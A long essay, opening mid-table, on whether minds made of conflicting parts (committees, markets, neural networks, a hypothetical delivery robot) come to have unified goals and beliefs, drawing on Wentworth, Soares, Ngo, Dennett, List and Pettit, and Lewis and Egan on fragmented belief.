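|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

From time to time somebody offers John and David a different pizza in exchange for the one they have. They accept only if both prefer the new one. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, since each gains a point. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. To an outside observer, the pair appears to have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

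No trader can lead them through a series of swaps back to where they started, because every swap they accept raises both scores. But no single utility scale describes their preferences. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each equal anchovy and so equal each other, but both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Wentworth argued that any preferences over a finite number of options, if they contain no cycles, match those of some committee that acts only when all its members agree. His favourite example was a financial market, which offers little chance of a sure profit but has no utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders. Two markets with the same prices can respond differently to the same news if different people have the money.

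A single agent with a preferential gap behaves in the same way as a committee, so the behaviour alone does not show that a committee produced it. A reader also objected that people who think the mind has parts usually mean more than that it behaves like a committee. Wentworth conceded that most of his argument was about behaviour, but offered the plausible conjecture that evolution would favour real committees. If a mutation changes what one member of a committee wants, the committee's preferences still cannot form a cycle, but a mutation in some other design might easily create one.

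### Why the committee might merge

Wentworth begins *Why Not Subagents?* by admitting that he had missed something that Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, pointed out to him. Traders may be unable to exploit the committee, but its members can do better by making a deal.

John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that without the deal they would have mushroom on 40 evenings out of 100, anchovy on 30 and pepperoni on 30. David's total is 40 × 1 + 30 × 3 + 30 × 2 = 190, and John's is 40 × 2 + 30 × 1 + 30 × 3 = 200. If the deal moves ten evenings from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, David's total rises to 200 and John's to 210. The net effect is to replace ten mushroom evenings with pepperoni evenings, which both prefer.

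The pair now ranks sausage above pepperoni, then anchovy, mushroom and cheese. This is neither David's ranking nor John's, but it is complete.

The deal can fail if one kind of swap comes up more often than the other. If it moved only 5 evenings from mushroom to anchovy but 20 from anchovy to pepperoni, David's total would fall from 190 to 180 and he would refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. When John and David sign, they draw a random number that gives David's promise only a one-in-four chance of taking effect. On average, 5 evenings then move from anchovy to pepperoni, matching the 5 that move from mushroom to anchovy. David can expect 195 and John 205, so both gain.

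In the general argument, members can gain from a randomised deal whenever the group prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third, as with the toppings. Once no such trio is left, the options that the group cannot rank against each other fall into sets, and the sets form a single ranking. The group then behaves like one agent maximising a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive sketch, and it gives a ranking of outcomes rather than the full scale of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which also covers gambles.

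For the deal to work, David and John must agree about which offers are likely to come, or there may be no odds that both find attractive. They must think ahead when they sign, which they never do when trading in the simple model. If they might learn something later, they need to agree on a policy for responding to news instead of a fixed list of promises. They must also agree on how to share the gains, and somebody must enforce the promises afterwards.

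The deal shows how agents with different goals might come to act as one if they already agree about the facts. This need for shared beliefs is a problem for anyone who uses the deal to predict that divided minds will become unified. Agents with different beliefs could bet against each other or sell each other insurance, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this might repair the argument, but they don't work out how.

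Foresight is less of a difficulty, because a designer or the training process could arrange the deal for the members. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. If two parts of a network lose reward by blocking each other, training can change both without either having to plan, bargain or keep a promise.

Markets are an awkward case for the argument. Most economists think that real markets do not behave like a single maximiser. If so, *Why Not Subagents?* implies that somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts, and it asks why economists haven't already done this. The likely answer is that contracts are expensive. Lawyers and bankers have been looking for profitable deals for centuries, so if markets still lack a single goal, many of the remaining deals would probably cost more to make than they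 would gain.

### Tangled minds that tidy themselves

Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of makeshift parts, with no separate component that holds the goal. He thinks that what they eventually do will depend on how they resolve their internal tensions. But he believes that a mature superintelligence will have removed most of this disorder and will pursue a particular goal, at least in its behaviour. He also guesses, less confidently, that its internal design will be tidy.

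He allows that a belief-desire description may be useful even during the tangled stage. If a system can reliably force the future into a narrow range of outcomes, he thinks it will usually be reasonable to describe it as pursuing an objective, however messy it is inside. He stated these views to correct a misunderstanding of his position and said he was not arguing for them, so they are best read as a forecast that needs support from arguments like the pizza deal.

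One reader replied that humans are the only general intelligence we know of, and they seem to stay unsure about their goals. Greater generality need not make goals clearer, because people define goals in terms of abstractions that change as they learn. For example, a machine that wants to fill lakes with water might discover that both ordinary water and heavy water fit its idea of water. As it became more intelligent, it would learn a great deal about hydrogen, but not which kind of water it was supposed to want.

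One part of the machine might make heavy water while another kept replacing it with ordinary water, which is the kind of wasteful conflict Soares expects to disappear. The machine could also settle on one kind of water, divide its efforts nine to one, or hold off from anything irreversible until it knew more. In every case but the first, its parts would be working together. The reply is a good objection to the idea that a mature mind must have one sharp goal, but a unified mind can still be unsure what it wants.

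Sohl-Dickstein accepts that Soares's outcome is possible, although his own hot mess theory holds that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent. Sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent. He suggests treating any simultaneous rise in intelligence and coherence as a warning sign.

### A coalition that stays a coalition

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a capable agent may remain a coalition. He describes agents as made up of smaller agents, which both cooperate and compete and may have parts of their own. He calls this coalitional agency.

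He starts with what happens when maximisers merge. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under assumptions that look reasonable, a group that maximises expected utility must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes and each values every cake equally. If Alice's weight is even slightly larger than Bob's, the merged agent gives her all ten. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets them, and the smallest bribe could decide the split. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for control, but the loser would have a strong motive to back out.

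A critic replied that this result depends on valuing every cake equally. Someone who did so would trade five cakes for a slightly better than 50% chance of ten. Most people care less about the tenth cake than the first. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, splitting ten cakes equally gives a total utility of √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5, while giving them all to one person gives √10 ≈ 3.2. A merged agent that weights both people equally would then split the cakes.

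Ngo largely accepted this, and his better argument concerns trust. Alice gains by exaggerating her needs while they set the weights, and either may break the deal later. He therefore expects the members of a coalition to prefer procedures in which each does best by following the rules honestly. A familiar example is one person cutting the cake and the other choosing a piece.

To combine beliefs, Ngo suggests a prediction market in which sub-agents trade tickets that each pay 100 if a given outcome occurs. Suppose tickets for rain and tickets for dry weather both sell at 60. Any sub-agent can sell one of each for 120, pay out 100 whatever the weather, and keep 20. Competition to do this pushes the prices down until they add up to about 100. The sub-agents may still disagree about the weather, but the coalition as a whole is no longer open to a Dutch book. He proposes auctions for choosing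 between plans and votes for settling values. An observer could then treat the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals.

Another critic objected that merging would still be better. If the members could all gain from a different arrangement, they would have good reason to adopt it, and once no such improvements were left, they would act like a single maximiser of a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo replied that they could reach that point by giving one member complete control and trusting it to respect the others' interests, but the others would have no way to make it do so. Countries accept the inefficiency of democracy for much the same reason.

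A third participant suggested that two AI systems could build a successor together, each watching the other, and give it everything they own. Ngo thinks this might work for systems whose goals are explicit in their code. Merging goals is much harder for neural networks, because nobody knows how to read a network's goals from its weights well enough to do it.

The disagreement therefore depends a good deal on what the parts are. Separate AI systems with different owners would face the problem of trust that Ngo describes, and might remain a coalition as long as they could not verify each other's promises. The problem seems much smaller inside a single network, where training can alter all the parts without any agreement among them. Ngo describes his theory as tentative, and it is not yet formal enough to test.

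### Long tasks and large firms

Developers are now working hard to train AI systems to finish long tasks. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of *The Hot Mess of AI*, argues that this amounts to training them to be coherent. A commenter on the critique adds that solving a new problem usually means breaking it into problems one can already solve and combining the results, which requires consistency over many steps.

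A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose that at each step of a task there is a 1% chance that one part of the system ruins another part's work, and that the system never notices the damage. It will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. It would have to reduce these clashes to about one step in 1,400 to finish half of its 1,000-step tasks. Real systems can find and repair some of their mistakes, so they can tolerate more clashes, but repairs take time.

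One of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI* agreed with the critique that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured. The paper studied whether a model makes the same errors when it attempts a task repeatedly. Training for long tasks encourages a model to make fewer errors, but the remaining ones need not become more alike. The critique gives the example of a system that has almost no error, nearly all of it random. The system would count as highly incoherent on the paper's measure, though it could be very good at long tasks.

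Training for long tasks acts only on conflicts that lower the score, so it will not remove every conflict. If a model treats a road as open when it writes letters and as closed when it plans journeys, it may do both kinds of task perfectly, and training will not correct the conflict until a task combines the two. Longer and more varied tasks are more likely to do so, which is a reason to expect systems to become more unified as developers train them on broader work.

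Large firms have long faced comparable pressure. Wasteful firms lose out to competitors, and managers can reorganise departments that get in each other's way. Yet in the discussion of the critique, one commenter thought Google was probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. The commenter distinguished "relative coherence", how well a system's parts work together compared with what small rearrangements could achieve, from "absolute coherence", the ability to put many things together at all. Google can coordinate far more work than ten people could, but it also misses many more opportunities to coordinate that work better.

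Sohl-Dickstein raises the opposite possibility, that an organisation's rules may direct many people towards a more coherent goal than any of them would pursue alone. Both could be true, since a large firm might be more coherent than its employees are in their private lives but less coherent than it was in its first year.

Competition allows this because removing a conflict also costs money. Suppose a firm's sales and billing departments keep separate customer lists and count "active customers" differently. The mismatch wastes 200,000 a year in staff time, but merging the lists would cost 5 million, which would take 25 years to recover. A sensible manager therefore leaves the lists alone. A rival that made its departments agree about everything would probably be less profitable. As the firm grows, it will acquire more disagreements of this size, and it can become richer and less unified at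 the same time.

An AI system may be able to reconcile its parts at a lower cost than an organization can, because a developer can retrain a network or give every instance the same updated file, while departments have staff with careers to protect and habits to unlearn. If reconciling the two lists cost 50,000 instead of 5 million, the manager would do it this year.

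## The view that a whole can hold beliefs whatever its parts do

A firm whose sales and billing departments count customers differently can still build a new factory because it expects demand to rise. Its competitors will predict its behaviour better if they assume it has this expectation, and they usually won't ask whether every department shares it. Interpretationists think belief requires only this kind of predictive success. If they are right, a mind whose parts never agree could still hold beliefs, as long as its overall behaviour fits those beliefs well enough.

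### Patterns in noisy data

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses pictures made of dots to explain what "well enough" could mean. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which gives five black bars. It also printed some dots in the wrong colour at random, more in some pictures than in others.

Sending an exact copy of the image by listing every dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message might give the rule for the bars and then list the dots that break it. In Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. He takes this idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that has no exact description shorter than itself.

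Information theory shows how the saving shrinks as the noise increases. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, the shortest way to specify the exceptions takes about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits on average, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

For the noise levels in Dennett's pictures, this gives:

| Wrong dots | Expected number | Bits to specify them |
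|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 |

At 33% noise, the rule for the bars saves at most 77 bits, minus the length of the rule. At 50% the picture is random, so stating the rule only makes the message longer.

People often don't need an exact copy, so they can use a shorter, less accurate description such as "bars with 25% noise". Dennett imagines two gamblers betting on the next dot. Jones uses the simple bar pattern and accepts that he will be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but each prediction takes him much more work. Brown claims that his pattern is more real. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich by making more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how dangerous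 errors are and how much calculation the gambler can do.

The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* says the problem is easier if the goal is to reproduce the statistics of a source rather than one particular signal. Noise is then simple to describe, since a coin is a perfect model of coin tossing. A technique also exists for building the smallest model that predicts as well as the signal allows. The review notes that nobody had proved that only one such model exists. If only one does, it would be the best pattern for Brown to look for, though Jones might still not want it because he needs to bet quickly.

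Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway, to extend his argument from dots to minds. Each cell is on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. Some shapes, such as the five-cell glider, travel across the grid, although no cell moves. Mathematicians have proved that a huge arrangement of such shapes can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess.

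An observer could predict the chess program's next move by calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. She could also assume that the program wants to checkmate its opponent, and work out its best move in her head. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine. But it takes far less work.

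The cells all follow the same rule, respond only to their neighbours and contain nothing about chess. So if the arrangement has beliefs about chess, a whole can have beliefs that none of its parts has. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that simple parts cannot add up to a believer. It is less helpful for understanding a divided mind, because the cells don't disagree about chess, and the example doesn't show what happens to the pattern when parts conflict.

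### When the pattern counts as belief

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe interpretationism as roughly the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Harvey Lederman and Simon Goldstein apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*.

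Goldstein and Levinstein write in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that an interpretationist takes a system's desires to be the goals that its actions promote. Its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. If a man who wants to stay dry carries an umbrella, he believes it may rain, because the umbrella helps him stay dry only if it rains.

*AI Wellbeing* describes a language agent that researchers gave the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, as part of its starting description. The agent then had a long series of conversations over the day, and a party gradually took shape. *AI Wellbeing* points out that, without the goal, little connects those conversations or explains why the party came together. In Dennett's terms, the goal compresses the record, since it summarises behaviour that would otherwise have to be listed one conversation at a time.

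Lederman and Mahowald start from the idea that a language model is like a printing press, which passes on meaning that people put into texts but adds none. This idea has trouble explaining cases in which a model makes up a name and uses it to refer to something new. They find these cases easier to explain by attributing beliefs and intentions to the model than by describing its internal workings. They call interpretationism stark and perhaps counterintuitive, and conclude only that anyone who gives it some credence, and accepts that it makes these cases evidence of belief, should become more confident that language models believe things.

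The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a bolder case in a 2025 defence of AI cognition. They start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They argue that mental states are connected, so answering a question is evidence of knowledge, and knowing something involves believing it. They reject the argument that a model cannot think because it is just predicting words, and they point out that people also make mistakes. They treat the model's behaviour as good evidence of belief, but they don't claim that belief consists in behaving this way.

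The delivery robot is an awkward case for their argument. It tells customers that the river bridge is open, then drives upstream to avoid it. If its answer is evidence that it believes the bridge is open, its route is equally good evidence that it believes the bridge is closed. Inferring the robot's beliefs from its behaviour therefore yields both, and nothing in the behaviour shows that one belongs to the whole robot more than the other does.

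An observer could remove the contradiction by supposing that the robot believes bridges are open to anyone who asks about them and closed to robots. This belief would fit everything the robot has done, but so would many other odd beliefs. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that a bizarre enough set of attitudes can rationalise any behaviour, so an observer needs some standard of what a rational agent in that position ought to believe. Dennett gives an example of interpretation without such a standard. If a woman pulls the trigger of a loaded gun, somebody could insist that she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, but would soon have to invent something else to explain why she thought so.

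Dennett's rule of thumb, as jbkjr (2021) summarises it in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, is to attribute to a system all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. If people are discussing politics in a pub while a television shows a football match, a football fan among them will probably know the score, but a companion bored by football may not.

The rule assumes that information which reaches one part of a system is available to the rest. When the delivery robot's road feed reports that the bridge is closed, the robot counts as believing this under the rule, because closures affect its deliveries. That belief correctly predicts the robot's route but not what it tells customers, because the feed never reaches the part that talks to them.

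Some systems may not fit any interpretation well. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a language model could contain states that represent the world and still behave in ways too disorganised for it to have beliefs or desires. They don't need a sharp boundary, since fit comes in degrees. Someone who wants to predict a system's behaviour without settling whether it has beliefs can speak of quasi-beliefs, which are defined by the same test but need not be real beliefs.

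### How much a single belief leaves out

Suppose an engineer tests the robot in ten situations. In seven, the speech part, which treats the bridge as open, controls what the robot does. In the other three, the route planner, which treats the bridge as closed, controls it. The engineer describes the robot as believing that the bridge is open, which predicts seven of the ten results.

A 30% error rate is less acceptable here than it was for Jones, who got rich with a worse one, because his errors fell anywhere in the picture and the robot's are all about movement. If the company then uses the robot mainly for driving, so that the planner settles seven situations in ten, the same description will be right only three times in ten. The engineer would predict more accurately by tossing a coin, although nothing inside the robot has changed.

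| Description of the robot | Tests: 7 speech, 3 movement | In use: 3 speech, 7 movement |
|---|---|---|
| It believes the bridge is open | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| It believes the bridge is closed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| "Open" guides speech and "closed" guides movement | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

More generally, if the speech part settles a fraction *s* of the situations, "open" is right with frequency *s* and "closed" with frequency 1 − *s*. One of them is always right at least half the time, but which one changes as *s* passes one half. An accuracy score is therefore little help in predicting performance on a new mix of tasks unless the engineer also knows which part settled each test.

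Over a long record, the third description is the shortest, even though it has to state two beliefs and a rule for which part is in charge. In 1,000 situations with the original mix, an engineer who keeps the single belief needs about 1,000 × *H*(0.3) ≈ 880 bits to specify its 300 exceptions as if they were random. With the two beliefs and the rule, she has no exceptions to specify, however long the record gets, because she has found, as Brown did, a pattern in what had been taken for noise.

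The short description is still useful. A manager who only reads transcripts of conversations with customers will never see it fail. It becomes dangerous when he forgets that he has seen only speech and relies on the description to decide where a customer should wait.

The longer description also depends on knowing which part is in charge. That is easy when one part talks and the other drives, but in a system with thousands of parts and a shifting division of labour, the rule might be nearly as long as the list of exceptions it replaced. Dennett makes a similar point against Paul Churchland, a philosopher who expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs. He argues that a description of every neuron would predict more than a description of someone's beliefs, but could be so cumbersome that nobody would want to use it.

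Dennett allows that two descriptions of a person's beliefs could both work well over the long run and still disagree about something momentous. For example, Brown may expect a woman, Ella, to take her own life when Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

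An engineer can open up the robot and find a deeper fact, which is that the road feed runs only to the planner. This explains every wrong prediction that comes from attributing a single belief to the robot. Dennett would count inspecting the robot this way as leaving the intentional stance and looking at how the system is built. That seems right, so the description that predicts all ten results is a hybrid. It attributes beliefs, but it needs some knowledge of the robot's engineering to establish when each one applies.

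### Committees as believers

A committee is a useful test of the view because its members clearly hold beliefs themselves and can disagree. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit study groups that form judgements by voting. Suppose three people on a flood board vote on whether the river will rise tonight (*p*), whether the wall is too low to hold it (*q*), and whether both are true.

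| | *p*: the river will rise | *q*: the wall is too low | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each board member is consistent, but the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q* and rejects "*p* and *q*". Drexler's three voting services had the same problem with their goals.

List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond simple majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of judgements for the group if it accepts any combination of individually consistent views, gives every member equal weight, and settles every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' votes on that proposition.

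A group can still be consistent if it gives up one of these conditions. The board could vote only on *p* and *q* and deduce the rest. It would then conclude that the river will rise and the wall is too low, though two of its three members disagree. With a third premise, the board can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Let *r* be the claim that the pumps have failed, and suppose that each member rejects a different one of the three premises and accepts the other two. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the board concludes that all three are true.

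The board could also take the questions in order and require each new answer to fit the earlier ones. If it votes on *p* and *q* first and accepts both, it must accept "*p* and *q*". If it starts with "*p* and *q*", rejects it and then accepts *p*, it must reject *q*. The same people with the same opinions reach different conclusions depending on the order of the questions. Letting Ana decide everything would avoid this, but it would ignore the others' opinions.

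Voting on premises also gives members a reason to misreport their beliefs. If Ben doesn't want the board to conclude that a flood is coming, he can vote against *p* even though he believes it. The board will then reject *p* and so reject "*p* and *q*".

A board that has repaired its judgements can have a belief that none of its members has. List and Pettit think such groups can be agents in their own right, and the case for this is good if the group acts on its conclusions. Someone who wants to predict whether the board will order an evacuation needs to know what the board has concluded, and a survey of its members' opinions about "*p* and *q*" would mislead her.

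But the members must keep a record of earlier verdicts, and whoever orders evacuations must follow the board's conclusion instead of their own. If Chloe runs the sirens and sounds them only when she expects a flood, the board's judgement no longer predicts whether they will sound. The delivery robot has no such arrangement. A vote between its speech part and its planner would change nothing unless both acted on the result.

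### Beliefs that nothing stores

Representationalists doubt that a predictive pattern is enough, because they think something inside the system must carry the belief. Fodor held that talk of beliefs works because a clean pattern really exists in the brain, partly hidden by noise like the bars in Dennett's pictures.

Dennett replies with a second set of pictures. He starts with blurry bands of dots and repeatedly places a small window over them at random. Each time, all the dots in the window take the colour that most of them already have. The bands gradually develop sharp edges, though no step contains a rule for drawing bars. He suggests that language does something similar for belief. Words are discrete, so a person whose state of mind is complicated and graded will still produce a definite sentence.

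His best-known example of a belief that isn't stored anywhere comes from the 1978 collection *Brainstorms*. A programmer complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, since an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many things, but none of them amounted to "I should get my queen out early", and the tendency emerged instead from parts that did other jobs.

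*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, applies this idea to neural networks. The chess system AlphaZero might prefer one move to another because it searched many possible continuations and the first move had a better average result. The system as a whole knows which move is better, but the reasons may not be held anywhere inside it. Bacteria are a more extreme case. They pursue reproductive success rather well through many separate behaviours, and presumably none of them represents that goal.

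In response to the chess case, Fodor agreed that a system need not store the rules it follows. He required only that it represent what it reasons about, such as positions on the board. On this view, bringing the queen out early is a habit of the program, not a belief. The distinction has some merit, because a player who believed that early queen moves were good could change her mind after reading a book that refuted the idea, while the program has nothing it could revise in this way. But the distinction does not matter to an opponent who is planning the next ten moves.

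It matters more to anyone who looks inside a system for signs of disunity. If two tendencies of this kind conflicted, neither would be stored as a statement, so the conflict would have to show up in behaviour. Smith and colleagues accept that intentional language might describe a system well even if the system has no easily accessible internal representations that match the description. This is an obvious difficulty for deception detectors that rely on finding such representations.

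The philosophers William Ramsey and Stephen Stich, with Joseph Garon, turned this kind of doubt into an argument against belief itself in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They argued that the common-sense view of belief depends on what they called propositional modularity, the idea that each belief is stored separately enough to act, or fail to act, on its own. The term does not refer to modules as parts of a mind. For example, Alice may have two reasons to go to her office: to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant. On that view, it is possible that only the first reason got her out of the house, even though the second would have been enough.

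They then trained a small neural network to judge whether sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. It had sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output, and it learned to answer correctly. But no separate part of it held the information about dogs, because the same weights also helped produce the other answers. When they trained a second network with one extra statement, its weights were different, and they could find no feature shared by both networks that might be the belief that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

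An interpretationist can accept everything about the network and still deny that belief requires separate storage. She seems to lose the difference between Alice's two reasons, but she can recover some of it by replacing the question about hidden causes with one about what Alice would have done in other situations. If Alice would have stayed at home on a day when the e-mail system was down, even with her assistant in the office, then the e-mails mattered more to her. This test may not settle every case.

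The network is also weak evidence about minds, because it only sorts statements into true and false and has no desires. It is almost the opposite of a modular mind, because its information is so thoroughly mixed that retraining it on one statement could change its answers to the others. Large language models may store facts more separately, but that needs its own evidence.

Other accounts of belief require unity more directly. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four standards for deciding whether an internal state is a belief: it should be accurate, fit with other such states into a unified picture of the world, occur across different domains, and guide what the system does. The state in the planner that tracks the closed bridge is accurate and guides the robot's driving. It fails the other two standards because it contradicts what the speech part uses and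 plays no role in conversation. The paper argues for starting from behaviour, and a researcher who does so will at least discover this state.

### Right behaviour from the wrong insides

Ned Block made the classic case against judging minds by behaviour alone in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write out every sensible conversation lasting, say, an hour. Their machine, which philosophers later nicknamed Blockhead, finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It seems intelligent to the person typing, but it only looks up its replies.

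No one could build Block's machine. If a person had a choice of only 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, thirty turns would give 10<sup>90</sup> possible conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that any machine small enough to exist must use the same information in many different conversations, and so must have something more like a mind inside. This reply supports using the tests on real machines, but it doesn't defend the definition, because Block needs only a possible case in which the behaviour fits and the beliefs are missing.

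An interpretationist can either accept that Blockhead has beliefs or add a requirement about how a believer produces its behaviour. The second choice seems more sensible, though it gives up the claim that internal workings are irrelevant to belief. Blockhead's conversation is perfectly coherent even though none of its entries draws on any other. If a bridge closed, the programmers would have to find and rewrite every conversation that mentioned it, whereas a believer with one record of the bridge would need to change only that record.

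A commenter on jbkjr's essay gives a simpler example, in which a metal ball rolls around a table as if pursuing a goal because somebody is moving it with a magnet. The intentional stance predicts the ball's movements well, but the goal belongs to the person with the magnet. The same could be said of Blockhead, since all the intelligence in its answers came from its programmers.

Interpretation could also miss beliefs that are there. In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies discusses Karl, a character invented by the philosopher David Lewis. Karl believes he is a fool and wants to be famous, but these attitudes have such abnormal causes and effects that the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include them. Lewis's solution was that Karl has these attitudes because he is in the physical states that play their normal roles in other people. Smithies objects that this doesn't help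 with a solitary creature of an unknown kind, which has no normal fellows for comparison.

Smithies's own view is that to believe something is to feel convinced of it, or to be disposed to. A firm or a flood board presumably feels nothing, so it would have no beliefs, even if attributing beliefs to it predicted its behaviour well. A badly divided mind could still have many. An interpretationist would say that a mind with enough disorder has no beliefs, but on Smithies's view it may only be irrational. His view is of little use to an engineer, because nobody has a reliable way to check whether a machine feels convinced of anything, but it does show that disorder counts against belief only on some theories of what belief is.

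### Why the fit should last

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more practical objection in the discussion of jbkjr's essay. People who argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk predict that a system will do something it has never done before, and they usually explain this by saying it will pursue the wrong goal. If having a goal means only that people can reliably predict the system by taking the intentional stance, Shah asks why those predictions should stay reliable in situations unlike any observed so far, none of which included human extinction. He thinks the argument needs other support, such as details of how the system works, trends in the evidence, or what its training tends to produce.

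jbkjr replied that an observer can demand a description that also works in new situations. To build one, she needs further assumptions about the system's design that mirror what actually causes its behaviour. The intentional stance would still explain what people mean by an agent, but it would not by itself support a forecast of catastrophe. Shah agreed with all of this.

Dennett gives part of an answer in *Real Patterns*, where he points out that some regularities last because selection favours them. A good designer would build in wise rules of thought, so systems that shape themselves tend to arrive at them, much as birds' wings came to fit the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. Training might preserve a pattern of belief in a machine for the same reason, but only where breaking the pattern puts the system at a disadvantage, and Shah is worried about situations that training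 never covered.

Disunity strengthens his objection. Suppose all ten of the engineer's tests had been conversations. She could have predicted every result by assuming that the robot believed the bridge was open, but the same assumption would have given her the wrong prediction for the first drive. If she knew that a single record of the bridge controlled both speech and movement, ten conversations would have been good evidence about how the robot would drive too. She can correctly describe what the robot has done without knowing whether it is unified, but she needs some evidence of unity before she extends that description to a kind of task she hasn't tested.

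## The view that beliefs belong to parts, contexts or characters

In the description that predicted all ten of the delivery robot's tests, the speech part held one belief about the bridge and the route planner held another. Some philosophers think people must be described this way too. If they are right, a divided mind has beliefs, but an observer has to say which part holds each belief, or in which situations the mind acts on it.

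### Streets, maps and line-ups

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis gives as an example three beliefs he once held about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. A line within 20 degrees of east–west and another within 20 degrees of north–south must be at least 50 degrees apart, so his three beliefs could not all be true.

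According to Lewis, his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the street, another contained his belief about the railway, and both contained his belief that the street and railway were parallel. He counted as believing anything true according to at least one fragment. Since no fragment contained all three beliefs, he never believed their conjunction, and he avoided trouble by not reasoning from a mixture of fragments. When he finally put the beliefs together, he changed his mind and decided that the street and railway both ran northeast–southwest.

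Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, explains why it isn't enough to say that Lewis had one set of beliefs with a contradiction in it. Lewis didn't give up whenever he had to find his way around Princeton. He behaved like someone with one consistent map when he was on the street and a different consistent map when he was on the train. Egan borrows an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, who compares belief to an atlas from which we choose the map to steer by. A good description has to include when the person uses each map as well as what is on it. Otherwise it would also fit a man who used the railway map on the street and the street map on the train.

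Knowing where someone is may not be enough to tell which set of beliefs is guiding him. In a case that Egan adapts from Robert Stalnaker, Ron plays expert chess in a common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. One set of beliefs guides his moves while another guides his advice at the same time.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, index a person's information to the tasks it is available for. They compare an ordinary phone book with one sorted by number. Both contain the same listings, but only the second lets a reader quickly find out who has a given number. Memory can work the same way. In their example, Jack can't name the person in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she lives there.

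The same method can describe conflicting beliefs. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness to a crime whose account of the culprit depends on how the police ask:

| Task | Information available to the witness |
|---|---|
| Picking the culprit out of a line-up | He had a thin, bearded face |
| Helping an artist to draw him | He had a fat, beardless face |

The witness is confident both times, so it would be wrong to call her uncertain. Saying that she believes both things leaves out which face goes with which task. That description would also fit a second witness who draws the beard and picks clean-shaven men. The table distinguishes the two witnesses. We can also use it to predict what the first witness will do, if we assume that she acts to satisfy her desires given the information available for her current task.

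Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this into a decision theory. Each choice condition *c* has its own set of probabilities *P*<sub>c</sub>, and a rational agent in that condition chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility, which we can write as the sum over all possible states *s* of

*P*<sub>c</sub>(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

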